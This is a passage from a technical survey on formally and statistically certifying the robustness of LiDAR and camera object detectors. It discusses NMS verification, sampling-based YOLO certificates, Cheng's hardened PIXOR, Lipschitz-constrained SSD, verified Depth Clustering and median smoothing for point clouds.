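Binary variables select which argument each minimum or maximum returns, and multiplying width by height adds quadratic terms. This makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, which Liu and colleagues solve with the commercial solver Gurobi. Like Elboher and colleagues, they avoid division. For a chosen value t, they minimize the shared area minus t times the combined area. If the minimum is not negative, the IoU cannot fall below t. Halving the range for t seventeen times determines the lowest IoU to within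 0.00001. One object takes 4.9 seconds on average, because simple checks rule out most boxes beforehand.

However, the algorithm printed in the paper does not match the definition. It separates boxes that certainly have the right class from boxes that only may have it, and it treats only the second group as possible deleters. In the three-box example, all three boxes are certainly cars, so the algorithm would never compare B with A. It would certify an IoU of 1, although the detector's best box can have an IoU of only 0.54. The algorithm can also count a box of uncertain class as safe. The proof about safe boxes still holds, but the validity of the paper's certificates depends on whether the code used in the experiments checks every possible deleter.

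### Sampling the outputs instead of bounding them

The NMS test needs a range for every network output. Liu and colleagues say basic bound propagation would need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO model with 640 × 640 pixel images, so they estimate the ranges from random samples.

The method first runs the detector on 30,000 randomly altered copies of an image and records vⱼ, the largest change seen in each output j. It then runs the detector on a second batch of 5,000 copies and finds c, the smallest single factor for which c·vⱼ is at least as large as every change in output j, for all j. Each output's range is its original value plus or minus c·vⱼ.

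The guarantee has two parameters. With a confidence of at least 1 − β, a new random copy stays within all the ranges with a probability of at least 1 − α. The second batch must contain at least

N = 2·ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2·ln(2/α)/α

copies. For α = β = 0.01, that is 1,983.

The number of outputs does not appear in this formula because each copy contributes only one number, r, the largest ratio of any output's change to its vⱼ. The factor c is the largest r in the second batch. If more than 1% of all possible copies had an r above c, the chance that the batch contained none of them would be at most 0.99ᴺ. With 459 or more copies this chance is below 1%, so the formula is more conservative than necessary. Bounding the IoU of all 25,200 boxes separately with the same theory would take more than 11 million samples.

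These ranges treat every output as independent, so Z includes combinations that the network never produces. If the NMS test fails, the solver returns one output y in which the object disappears. The method then uses further samples to estimate how close the network's real outputs come to y. If the distance is at most 0.01, the method reports the detector as unsafe. Otherwise it removes a ball of that radius around y from Z and repeats the test.

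Each round of this refinement weakens the guarantee. After T rounds, the share of random changes that may fail grows to (1 + T)·α, and the confidence falls to roughly 1 − (1 + T)·β. Liu and colleagues use one round with α = β = 0.0099, so they certify with 98% confidence that the object survives at least 98% of random changes. The certificate takes 37,000 samples per object and applies to each object separately. For five objects in one image, adding up the allowed failures guarantees, with 90% confidence, only that all five survive at least 90% of random changes.

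### What the YOLO certificates achieved

Liu and colleagues tested eight YOLO models on 100 photographs containing more than 520 objects. Every pixel could change by up to 1/255 or 2/255. To check the certificates, they tried a million more random changes on each object.

For YOLO11m and changes of up to 1/255, 363 objects survived all million changes and 164 disappeared at least once. The method certified 95.0% of the first group and 3.0% of the second, or about five objects. Across all models and both sizes of change, it certified between 85% and 97% of the objects that survived every change and at most 3% of the others.

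Average running times ranged from 43 to 147 seconds, compared with 444 to 618 seconds for a standard sampling method that used a million samples and gave a weaker guarantee.

The certified IoUs were much less precise. At τ = 0.5, they differed by an average of 0.42 to 0.53 from the lowest IoU that a gradient-based attack found. In a separate experiment with other values of η and ι, the differences were only 0.07 to 0.16, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

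The same approach can also cover false detections, by checking that every box that could reach the minimum score has an IoU of at least τ with some real object. The check does not need to include NMS, because NMS only deletes boxes. On ten images it certified 86% to 92% of the robust cases, depending on the type of noise. It does not rule out two boxes on the same object.

### Two meanings of "guarantee"

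Liu and colleagues accept that sampling gives no deterministic proof but call it "the most practical means to verify YOLO in a reasonable time". Brückner and colleagues object that the method "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models".

Brückner and colleagues require a certificate to hold for every input in the perturbation set, so by their standard the five YOLO11m objects that disappeared had false certificates. Liu and colleagues use a certificate to guarantee that an object survives a given share of random changes. A 98% guarantee is compatible with five objects vanishing in at least one of a million trials. Both descriptions of the method are accurate, but they differ over which property to call "certified". Brückner and colleagues don't explain the remark about small models. Liu and colleagues also describe a deterministic version of the refinement for small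 ReLU networks, based on linear relaxation.

Random samples may never come near the worst case, which matters most when someone chooses the perturbation deliberately. Suppose a car's score depends equally on the 300 coordinates of 100 points, and each coordinate can shift by up to ε. An attacker who shifts them all in the harmful direction changes their sum by 300ε. If the shifts are instead independent and uniformly random, the sum has a standard deviation of 10ε, and even a one-in-a-million draw reaches only about 48ε. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of their certified objects the gradient-based attack made disappear, which would show how large this gap is in practice.

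They reply that their target is sensor noise, and that requiring robustness to every possible change often makes a detector perform worse. That is reasonable for noise if the assumed distribution is realistic. But 98% is low for a scanner that sweeps ten times a second. If the noise in each sweep is independent, the certificate allows one failure every five seconds on average. Reducing the allowed failure rate to one in a million, with 99% confidence, would take 38 million samples by their formula.

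The deterministic proofs have a much narrower scope. IoUCert handles single-object images of up to 128 × 128 pixels and perturbations such as a change in brightness, whereas Liu and colleagues test unmodified detectors on 640 × 640 images with several objects and let every pixel change independently.

Researchers who use sampling also disagree about the terms. Blohm, Indri and colleagues write in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* that sampling-based approaches provide no formal guarantees. Their own method for classifiers combines random sampling with a local robustness check on each sampled input.

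Deterministic certificates may not hold for the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers bound what a network would output at full precision, while the deployed network computes with rounded numbers and may give different results from run to run. NMS can amplify these small differences. If A and B have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can decide whether the detector reports one car or two. A verifier can account for this by treating two scores as unordered unless they differ by more than the largest possible rounding error.

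### Cars cannot overlap on the road

LiDAR detectors usually compute overlap for NMS in a bird's-eye view, which helps a verifier. In a camera image, a car can partly cover the one behind it, so the boxes of two real cars may overlap heavily. Yin and colleagues note that objects are sparser in a bird's-eye view, where perspective does not compress distances. Two cars can't occupy the same piece of road, so their true boxes have an IoU of zero.

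The estimates in this paragraph come from box geometry, not from a published verifier. Two 3.9 × 1.6 m cars parked side by side with a 0.5 m gap have centres 2.1 m apart. With an NMS threshold of 0.5, a box can delete an identical box beside it only if their centres are at most 0.53 m apart. As long as the errors in the two predicted centres add up to less than 1.57 m, neither car's box can delete the other's. A verifier that proves this for all the boxes on both cars can run the NMS test on each car separately.

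Few boxes then remain to compare. With anchors 0.4 m apart, as in SECOND, only 12 of the about 70,000 other anchors in the sweep have the same heading as a given car anchor and an IoU of at least 0.5 with it. The network's offsets can move a few more boxes above that threshold.

Pedestrians leave less room for error. If two people stand shoulder to shoulder and their boxes are 0.6 m wide, the errors in the two centres can total only 0.4 m before one box might suppress the other. Loose bounds can therefore make suppression appear possible between the boxes of separate people.

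PointPillars ignores rotation in NMS, so a verifier can use bounds for axis-aligned boxes. For detectors that include rotation, the earlier bound on turning a box also limits how much the overlap can grow. A turn of up to φ radians can add at most φ·(l² + w²)/4 to the overlap area. For example, two parallel boxes of 3.9 × 1.6 m whose centres are 1.5 m apart lengthwise have an IoU of 0.44, so neither suppresses the other at a threshold of 0.5. If the heading of one box is uncertain by 5 degrees, the bound allows an IoU of up to 0.51, and the verifier has to consider both outcomes.

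The sampling method could in principle also work for LiDAR. The argument about the ratio r does not assume a continuous detector, so it also covers voxelization and sparse convolution. The number of anchors is fixed, as the method requires, but the solver would need a new formula for rotated boxes. Yin and colleagues measured 71 milliseconds per sweep for the first stage of CenterPoint with a VoxelNet backbone. At that speed, 37,000 samples would take about 44 minutes.

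### CenterPoint picks peaks and still runs NMS

CenterPoint first narrows down the possible detections by picking the peaks of its heatmap. A peak is a cell that scores higher than its eight neighbours, so finding one involves no boxes and always compares the same cells. A verifier can therefore subtract each neighbour's score from the cell's, add the eight differences to the network as extra outputs, and bound them directly. If all eight are certain to be positive, the cell is certain to be a peak.

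Peaks can be as unstable as boxes. If three cells in a row have values of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.60 and all surrounding cells are lower, the middle cell is the only peak. If its value drops to 0.59, the two outer cells become peaks instead.

The candidate-box rule can avoid this problem because a cell competes only with its neighbours. If every edge cell in a square of cells around a real car is certain to score below the highest guaranteed score among the inner cells, the highest-scoring cell in the square is always an inner cell. All eight of its neighbours are also in the square, so apart from exact ties it must be a peak. The verifier only has to show that every inner cell that could score highest predicts an acceptable box, without identifying which cell scores highest. This argument follows from the definition of a peak and is not a published method.

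Suppose three inner cells have scores in [0.55, 0.70], [0.60, 0.80] and [0.50, 0.65], and no other cell in the square can exceed 0.40. The highest guaranteed score is 0.60, and all three cells can exceed it, so any of them could have the highest score. All three must therefore predict a good box, but CenterPoint trains box predictions only at the cell of the true centre.

CenterPoint still runs NMS on peaks before producing final detections, both in the paper and in code. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet3d.models.dense_heads.centerpoint_head*, an implementation of CenterPoint, imports two versions of NMS. One uses boxes seen from above, and the other, circle NMS, uses only the distance between centres.

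Circle NMS is simpler to verify because it ignores a box's size and heading. The test for safe boxes still works if "has an IoU of at least η" is replaced with "lies within the radius r". According to MMDetection3D's *box3d nms*, an object counts only if no centre with a higher confidence lies within r. Read literally, this means a deleted centre can still delete others. Suppose A outscores B and B outscores C, and B is within r of both A and C, but A and C are not within r of each other. The literal rule keeps only A, while a greedy algorithm keeps A and C. A verifier has to model the code's actual behaviour, which may differ from the description.

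*CenterNet3D* (2020) describes a LiDAR detector that drops NMS and selects detections only by finding peaks. It keeps a cell if its value is at least as high as those of its eight neighbours, so two tied neighbours can both survive, whereas CenterPoint's strict comparison would reject both. Removing NMS eliminates the overlap decisions, but any uncertainty about a box still affects which cells become peaks, because CenterNet3D computes its final scores from the centre and corner points of the predicted boxes.

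## Certifying part of a detector, or replacing the parts that resist

The steps that cause a verifier the most trouble (voxel assignment, occupancy masks and NMS) contain no learned parameters. Nearly all of a detector's weights are in the convolutions between them. The PointPillars encoder has one linear layer from nine features to 64, with 576 weights, while a single 3 × 3 convolution on the resulting 64-channel map has 36,864. Programmers can inspect the handwritten sorting and filtering code line by line, but not millions of trained weights, so a formal proof of the network adds the most. Existing tools can also handle networks of this kind. Brückner and colleagues, for instance, verified a camera detector with 11.3 million parameters.

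### What a certificate for the network alone proves

Let h be the feature map that a detector computes from a point cloud, and let F be the network that turns this map into scores and box offsets. A certificate for F with tolerance δ proves that

F(h′) has property P for every map h′ that has the same occupied voxels as h and differs from h by at most δ in each feature of those voxels.

The property P might be that a certain anchor scores at least 0.5 and predicts a box whose IoU with the real car is at least 0.7. The occupied voxels are fixed, so the masks in a sparse convolution are constants and standard bound propagation works.

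This statement about features becomes a guarantee about moved points only if every altered point cloud fills the same voxels and keeps each feature within δ of its original value. Both conditions can be met if no point is close enough to a voxel boundary to cross it. The bounds below follow from the encoders' formulas, not from a published LiDAR verifier.

δ is easy to find for a detector that describes each voxel by the plain mean of its points, because the mean moves by at most ε if no point moves by more than ε. A certificate that allows each mean coordinate to change by 1 cm therefore covers all point movements of up to 1 cm.

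PointPillars needs one more step. In one channel of its encoder, let a, c and m be the weights on a point's x coordinate, its offset from the pillar's centre and its offset from the mean, with any normalization included. If the pillar holds N points and each can move by up to ε along x, the value before the ReLU changes by at most

ε·(|a + c + m(1 − 1/N)| + |m|(1 − 1/N)).

The first term comes from the point's own movement and the second from the other points' movement, which shifts the mean. The y and z axes add terms of the same form, with c = 0 for height. Neither the ReLU nor the maximum over the points can enlarge a change, so the sum over the three axes is a valid δ for that channel. For the channel ReLU(10·d + 1), where d is the offset from the centre, movements of up to 1 cm give δ = 0.1.

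### When points can cross a boundary

These conditions rarely hold in practice. If points are spread evenly over 16 cm pillars and ε is 1 cm, about 23% of them can cross a pillar boundary, so the chance that none of a car's 100 points can cross is about one in 400 billion. To raise that chance to one half, ε would have to shrink to 0.28 mm, or to 0.28 µm for a whole sweep of 100,000 points. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) cites a range error of 2 cm for a Velodyne scanner. A certificate that fixes the occupied voxels therefore almost never covers ordinary sensor noise.

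It does cover errors in reflectance. A wet or dirty surface can change the strength of the echo, but the point stays in its voxel as long as the scanner still registers the echo. If reflectance can change by up to ρ, δ is ρ for a detector that uses plain means, and ρ times the absolute value of the reflectance weight for a PointPillars channel.

For detectors that use plain means, a larger δ can also cover points that switch between occupied voxels. With 5 × 5 × 10 cm voxels, a δ of 5 cm horizontally and 10 cm vertically is enough, because the mean position of a voxel's points always lies inside the voxel. The range for mean reflectance must include the reflectance of every point that could enter the voxel. The larger δ still doesn't cover a point that moves into an empty voxel or leaves a voxel empty.

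In PointPillars, whose backbone is dense, the earlier bounds for a single pillar can replace a fixed δ. The certificate then also covers crossings, but the intervals may be too wide for the proof to succeed.

Another option is to replace voxelization with something continuous. In the following sketch, which is not taken from a published detector, each point contributes to several pillars. Along the x axis, its weight in a pillar with centre c and width v is

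w = max(0, 1 − |x − c|/v).

A point at 0.31 m then has a weight of 0.56 in the pillar centred at 0.24 m and 0.44 in the one centred at 0.40 m. If it moves to 0.33 m, the two weights swap. If the encoder multiplies each point's output by its weight before taking the maximum, the output fades to zero as the point moves away from the pillar, and a smaller ε always gives tighter bounds. The disadvantages are that each point feeds up to four pillars, the verifier has to bound more products, the detector must be retrained, and a certificate for the new detector would not apply to the original.

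### Cheng's hardened detector

Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, rebuilt parts of the LiDAR detector PIXOR to prove properties of its bounding boxes. PIXOR records point density in a grid of 10 cm cells and processes the grid, viewed from above, with dense convolutions. It uses no anchors, and each 40 × 40 cm output cell predicts the probability that a car is nearby, the sine and cosine of the car's heading, the offset to its centre, and the logarithms of its width and length.

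Cheng starts from a safety specification that defines a critical area near the vehicle, where a missed car could cause an immediate collision. The detector must find every car in this area to within a fixed tolerance. The tolerance comes from the motion planner, which keeps a fixed buffer around each predicted box. If a real car sticks out of its predicted box by more than this buffer, the planner may steer the vehicle into it. The specification sets no limit on false detections and requires only good average performance outside the critical area.

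The hardened detector keeps PIXOR's trained backbone unchanged and gives it two heads. One is a copy of the original head and handles everything outside the critical area. The other handles the critical area and is trained further with a new loss. For an output cell that contains the centre of a car, this loss is zero if the probability is above the detection threshold and each of the other six outputs is within a tolerance δₖ of its label. An ordinary loss reaches zero only if the prediction matches the label exactly, which almost never happens.

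Cheng then works out how much larger a box must be to contain the real car whenever the loss is zero. Let l be the predicted length, L and W the largest length and width that the tolerances allow, φ the heading error, and d the largest distance between the predicted and true centres. The front and rear of the box must each move outward by at least

d + ½(L·cos φ + W·sin φ − l),

using the value of φ within the allowed range that makes this largest. The sides follow the same rule with length and width exchanged. For a 4 × 1.6 m box with tolerances of 10 cm along each axis, 5% in size and 5 degrees in heading, the front and rear move out by 31 cm and the sides by 36 cm. The result is a 4.61 × 2.32 m box that contains every car consistent with the prediction. However, its IoU with a 4 × 1.6 m car is at most 0.60, which KITTI would count as a miss. Containing the car and matching it closely are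 different properties, and a planner that wants to avoid collisions needs the first.

### Bounds that start three layers before the output

To make the new head robust, Cheng lets every value that enters its last three layers vary by up to Ξ during training and propagates the resulting intervals to the output. The robust loss uses the ends of these intervals. For a cell with a car, the lowest possible probability must be above the threshold, and for an empty cell, the highest possible probability must be below it. The other six outputs must stay within tolerance at both ends of their intervals.

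If this loss is zero for a cell in a training sweep, then for any other sweep whose features at that layer differ from the training sweep's by at most Ξ, the cell is guaranteed to still give the right answer and a box within tolerance of the label.

The proof thus covers only the last three layers, not the backbone. Cheng describes the allowed input changes only indirectly, as those that keep the features within Ξ. A point that moves into a new 10 cm cell changes the input abruptly, and the proof does not bound how much the backbone amplifies that change. Extending the intervals back to the input is possible in principle because PIXOR is dense. But Cheng trained the backbone without interval bounds, so the intervals would probably be very loose at the head.

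### Non-max-inclusion

Even a perfect head would not be enough with standard NMS, since a neighbouring cell might predict a worse box with a higher score and delete the good one. In the critical area, Cheng therefore uses an algorithm called non-max-inclusion, which merges overlapping boxes:

1. Discard all boxes below the probability threshold and sort the rest from highest to lowest.
2. Take the highest-scoring box and start a group with it.
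3. Move every remaining box that has a high IoU with that box into the group.
4. Output one box large enough to contain the whole group.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no boxes remain.

In the earlier three-box example, B, the middle box, matches the real car. If B has the highest score, all three boxes merge into one that is 6.4 m long. If A outscores B, then A and B merge into a 5.2 m box and C remains separate. Standard NMS would have deleted B in the second case, but with merging the car is inside an output box in both cases.

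This makes verification much easier. The groups still depend on which box scores highest and which IoUs reach the IoU threshold, but every box above the probability threshold ends up inside some output box. A verifier therefore only has to find one cell that is certain to pass the probability threshold and whose box, once enlarged, is certain to contain the car. It doesn't need to compare pairs of boxes.

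The algorithm's drawback is that it produces larger boxes. Cheng tried it on KITTI and found that up to 20 boxes could belong to one car. Merging them sometimes required making the box 60% wider and 30% longer, although the prototype enlarged boxes in fixed steps and did not search for the smallest fit. Even a perfectly centred box of that size has an IoU of only 0.48 with the car. It might also cover free road that the automated vehicle needs. Cheng treats false detections as a performance problem in automated driving, but as a safety problem in driver assistance systems, because unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision.

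### What the evaluation found

Cheng tested robust training on a small scale, using an open-source version of PIXOR on KITTI. Limiting the critical area to 30 × 30 m reduced the output map from 200 × 175 cells to 75 × 75 and let training run on one graphics processor with 11 GB of memory. With Ξ = 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.01 for each output, the robust loss was already zero for some models before any further training. Cheng interprets this as evidence that the networks naturally tolerate very small feature changes. The paper does not report the number of sweeps this result covers, results for larger values of Ξ, or the accuracy of a hardened detector.

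The published code also contains an error that affects the proof. It computes correct intervals for two convolutions, but in the final layer it computes the lower bound from only the lower inputs and the upper bound from only the upper inputs. This is wrong if any weight is negative. For example, if two features each lie between 0 and 1 and have weights of 1 and −1, their weighted sum can be anywhere from −1 to 1, but the code would give the interval [0, 0]. A loss of zero computed this way therefore does not prove that the outputs stay within tolerance. The final layer can be corrected by using the same rule as the two convolutions before it.

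The paper also makes a smaller mistake in its printed definition of the distance from a value to an interval, which gives a positive distance for most values inside the interval. Its PyTorch version is correct.

Later work on certifying detectors has concentrated on cameras. In their 2026 paper, Brückner and colleagues list five earlier detector verifiers, all of which take images as input. But the list leaves out Cheng's detector, so it may also have missed other LiDAR work.

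### Two camera detectors that are partly constrained

One of the five is a YOLO-based runway detector by Nirala and Sarkar (2025). According to Brückner and colleagues, it relies on interval bound propagation without branching and was tested only on toy models. Without branching, tight intervals depend on the network itself. Brückner and colleagues add that the method does not support prediction heads at several scales, nonlinear formulas for box coordinates or complex anchor structures. A LiDAR detector such as SECOND needs at least the last two.

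*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how much a camera detector's output can change when its input changes. A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, with both changes measured here by Euclidean distance. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if every layer has a constant of 1, the network's constant is at most 1.

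The smallest valid constant for a convolution is the largest singular value of its matrix. Lébé and colleagues reparametrize the convolutions of SSD to keep this value at or below 1, and keep the other singular values close to 1 so that training signals don't fade. They also replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups, and replace most max-pooling layers. One overlapping max-pooling layer remains, with a constant of 3.

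LipSSD applies these limits to the backbone and the classification head. Lébé and colleagues leave the box head unconstrained because, they explain, it is still unclear how well Lipschitz networks can perform regression. LipSSD keeps the original SSD's score threshold and NMS.

Lébé and colleagues test the detector with attacks and give no certificates. On the Pascal VOC image dataset, adding the Lipschitz limits to adversarial training raised mean average precision under unseen attacks by up to 15 points. On runway images and KITTI, the limits improved robustness while largely preserving accuracy on unaltered images.

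The design could still support a partial certificate. If the constant up to the class scores is 3, the gap between the "car" and "background" scores can shrink by at most 3√2 times the size of the image change. To resist every change of size 2, the budget of one attack in the paper, the gap would have to exceed about 8.5. This calculation follows from the definition of the constant and is not a result in the paper.

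This approach would certify only the scores. The box head also has a finite Lipschitz constant, which one could compute after training, but the training does not keep it small. The score threshold and NMS have no Lipschitz constant because their outputs can jump.

For LiDAR, this kind of limit would work better against changes to a few points than against noise in all of them. If all 64 features of one pillar change by 0.1, the Euclidean distance is 0.8. It rises to 62 if the features of 6,000 pillars change by that much, and the guaranteed limit on the output grows in proportion.

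### A separate detector that people can check

Bansal and colleagues avoid the problem by verifying Depth Clustering, a classical algorithm without learned weights that separates obstacles from the ground. On one processor core, it handles a cloud of 169,600 points in 40 milliseconds. They argue that neural networks are "inherently unverifiable" and should not be solely responsible for avoiding collisions. "Inherently unverifiable" is too strong today, since tools have proved properties of networks with more than 100 million parameters, but those proofs cover small changes to individual images.

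A rotating scanner records its returns in vertical columns. Starting from the lowest beam, the algorithm computes the slope of the line from each return to the next. The slope is about 0 degrees on a flat road and 90 on a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, 10 degrees in the tests, the algorithm labels that return and everything above it in the column as an obstacle.

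Suppose the last return from the road is 19.5 m away, and the next two beams reach a distance of 20 m at heights of 6 and 17 cm. A 10 cm kerb at that distance reflects only the lower beam. The slope from the road to that return is 6.8 degrees, so the algorithm classifies the kerb as ground. A 20 cm box reflects both beams, so the slope jumps from 6.8 to 90 degrees and the algorithm detects the box.

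The main theorem generalizes this. For an upright obstacle on flat ground with no noise, the algorithm detects the obstacle if and only if at least two beams hit it, or one beam hits it and the slope from the last ground return is above the threshold. With two hits, the slope goes from 0 to some angle and then to 90 degrees, so at least one of the two changes is 45 degrees or more.

The theorem depends on three assumptions:

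- **Every beam that hits a solid surface within range produces a recorded echo.** Rain, fog, dust and smoke can violate this, as can extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- **The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it.** At 75 m, with the scanner settings used in the tests, this takes just under 18 cm.
- **At least one beam hits the ground in front of the obstacle.** For the roof scanner in the Waymo data, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 m, which would need additional sensors lower on the vehicle.

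Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to slanted obstacles, obstacles above the ground and sloping roads. To account for noise, they derive the lowest and highest slope that a given range error can produce. This is the same idea as interval bound propagation, applied to a much shorter formula. In the 20 cm box example, a 2 cm error in each return could lower the 90-degree slope to about 70 degrees. That is far above the 6.8 degrees of the line below it, so the algorithm still detects the box.

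From these formulas and the Waymo scanner's beam angles, Bansal and colleagues calculate the smallest obstacle that the algorithm always finds at each distance. Within 75 m, it was less than 0.5 m tall for upright obstacles, for surfaces tilted to 60 degrees and for obstacles 27 cm above the road. These calculations leave out noise. An engineer who knows the smallest obstacle a vehicle must detect can use these limits to find the detection distance, then use the braking distance to find the maximum safe speed.

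They also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. Of 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 were far enough away for the theorem to apply and close enough to the vehicle's path to pose a collision risk. An automatic check counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the labelled box was too large or misplaced, and in ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes. This supports the theorem, but the researchers judged the disputed cases themselves and did not test the algorithm in bad weather.

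The algorithm cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post. Bansal and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because a vehicle that stays out of all occupied space avoids every collision. But predicting whether an object will move into the vehicle's path requires more information. If an obstacle's speed is unknown, they suggest assuming a high one, which makes the vehicle overly cautious.

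The proof also covers only the separation of obstacles from ground, not the steps that reduce false positives or draw boundaries around individual obstacles, as the follow-up *Perception Simplex* (2022) points out. So there is no proven limit on how often the vehicle would brake unnecessarily. *Perception Simplex* uses the algorithm in a collision-avoidance safety layer alongside the main perception system. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies a similar LiDAR method to air taxis. *Certified control* describes a runtime monitor tested on LiDAR obstacle detection and lane following, in simulation and on a physical racecar.

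### How close this comes to a proof from points to boxes

The table shows how much of the path from raw input to final boxes each method covers.

| Work | Input | What it proves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | points of a single object | the object's class | boxes, voxels |
| Cheng | features in a LiDAR detector | the outputs of the last three layers, and that a final box contains the car | voxelization, backbone |
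| Brückner and colleagues | camera image | the class and IoU of the top box | several objects, effects of NMS |
| Liu and colleagues | camera image | that an object survives NMS for most random changes | worst-case changes |
| Bansal and colleagues | LiDAR returns | that an obstacle is not taken for ground | classes, box boundaries |

None of these methods gives a deterministic proof from raw points to final boxes in a voxel-based detector.

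Some of these methods could be combined in a detector that assigns points to pillars with continuous weights, uses a dense backbone trained with interval bounds, and finishes with non-max-inclusion. The verifier would try to prove that at least one final box contains the car, however the points move within the limit. Each stage would either be continuous or preserve this property, so the verifier would not have to consider separate cases for occupied voxels or score orders. The bounds might still become too loose in the backbone, and only an experiment could show whether they do.

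The property would also need a limit on box size, since a detector that always outputs one huge box would otherwise satisfy it. Non-max-inclusion provides a limit in simple cases. If all predicted boxes are 4 m long, equally wide and aligned, and the IoU threshold is 0.5, a box can join a group only if its centre is within 1.33 m of the top box's centre. The merged box is then at most 6.67 m long.

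## Smoothing the whole detector with random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the risk of loose bounds in the backbone because it bounds no individual stage and uses only the detector's results on many noisy copies of the point cloud. Jumps in voxelization, sparse convolution or NMS therefore need no relaxation. The random sampling that drops excess points from full voxels is not a problem either, because it only adds another source of randomness. The guarantee applies to a new detector, which reports the median of the results.

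### From noise to percentiles

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced median smoothing and used it to certify camera detectors. Let f be one number that a detector outputs, such as a car's score or the x coordinate of its box. Median smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input coordinate and takes the median of f over that noise.

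For a threshold t, let P be the probability that f is at most t on a noisy copy of the input x. Suppose an attacker moves x by a Euclidean distance r before the noise is added. P can then fall, but never below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The worst case is a detector whose output crosses t at a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's movement. If x is σ·Φ⁻¹(P) away from that boundary, the noise stays on the right side with probability P, and the attacker uses up r of the distance.

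To bound the q-th quantile of f (q = 0.5 is the median), choose t so that P = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ) for the original input. After the attack, P is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ − r/σ) = q, so the q-th quantile is still at most t. The same argument works from below. Every attack of size r or less therefore leaves the q-th quantile between two quantiles of the original noisy outputs:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ).

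An attack of size r can move the median score no further than the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the scores on noisy copies of the original scan. If r = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. So if 84% of the noisy copies give a car a score of at least 0.6, no attack of that size can push the median score below 0.6. The argument does not require f to be continuous.

Averaging the outputs would give a much weaker bound than taking their median, because the bound on a mean depends on the full range of values f could take. Suppose a box's x coordinate can lie anywhere from 0 to 70 m, the detector places it within a centimetre of 20 m on every noisy copy, and r/σ = 1.41. The bound for the mean then allows any position from 1.7 to 56 m, while the median stays within a centimetre of 20 m.

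The true percentiles are unknown, so a certificate estimates them from samples and adds a margin for sampling error. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and r = 0.36, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. With 2,000 noisy copies per image, the 92.5th percentile of the samples is the 1,850th sorted value, but 99.999% confidence raises the safe upper limit to roughly the 1,900th. The remaining 0.001% chance of error comes only from the sampling. The certificate covers the worst attack of size r, unlike the sampling-based YOLO certificate, which covers a share of random changes.

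### Turning a list of boxes into fixed outputs

Taking a median requires the same quantity from every run, but a detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order vary. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position or score and give each place in the list four box coordinates and a class label as its outputs. They fill unused places with infinity. A label counts as certified only if its lower and upper limits are equal.

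Sorting alone is fragile. Suppose a LiDAR detector sorts three cars at 10, 20 and 30 m by distance and misses the nearest one in 40% of the noisy runs. In those runs, the second car moves into first place and the third into second, leaving third place empty. The medians are still 10, 20 and 30 m, but the 92nd percentiles are 20 m, 30 m and infinity, so one unreliable detection ruins all three certificates.

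Chiang and colleagues therefore divide the boxes into bins first, by class, location in a 3 × 3 grid, or both. If each of the three cars has its own bin, only the nearest loses its certificate. A box near the edge of a bin can still change bins between runs.

The heading of a LiDAR box adds a difficulty, because 359 and 1 degrees are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers. SECOND's front-back classifier can also flip the heading by half a turn without moving the box. When only the overlap matters, measuring headings relative to a fixed direction and ignoring half turns would avoid most of these jumps.

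### Early results on camera images

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They required an IoU of at least 0.5 and found the worst box with the corner method. A denoising network cleaned each noisy image before the detector processed it. The certificate remains valid with this step because it covers everything after the noise as one function.

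| Detector | Original accuracy | Smoothed | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask RCNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster RCNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

These were the first certificates for object detectors, and the smoothing required no retraining. But YOLOv3 lost a third of its accuracy, and very little of its accuracy was guaranteed. Binning and denoising both helped. In a separate comparison, sorting by score without bins gave a certified accuracy of 1.24%, while sorting by location with both kinds of bins gave 4.18%, the best result. Removing the denoiser from the best version lowered this to 0.44%.

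An attack on the smoothed detector reduced recall by only 1.1%, which Chiang and colleagues took as a sign that the certificate was quite loose. The attack took 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so a stronger one might have reduced recall further. The detector's true robustness lies somewhere between the certified figure and the attack result.

### How the bound scales to a point cloud

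In a point cloud, r combines the movements of all the points, so if N points each move by a distance d, then r = d·√N. The following figures come from applying the percentile bound with σ = 0.1 m and are not published results.

- Moving 200 points by 1 cm each gives r = 0.14 m, and the upper percentile is about 92.
- Moving 100,000 points by 1 mm each gives r = 0.32 m, and the upper percentile is above 99.9.
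- Moving 100,000 points by 1 cm each gives r = 3.2 m, and the share of outputs beyond the upper percentile is about 10⁻²¹⁹.

The first case is practical. The second needs at least 5,900 runs for 99% confidence, and the limit is then the most extreme output from any run. If the detector misses the car in even one run, the certificate fails. No number of runs could cover the third case, although 1 cm is less than the range error of a typical scanner.

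A certificate for r = 0.14 m covers every way of dividing that distance among the points, from moving one point by 14 cm to moving every point in the sweep by 0.45 mm. Smoothing therefore works better against attacks on a single object than against errors that affect the whole sweep.

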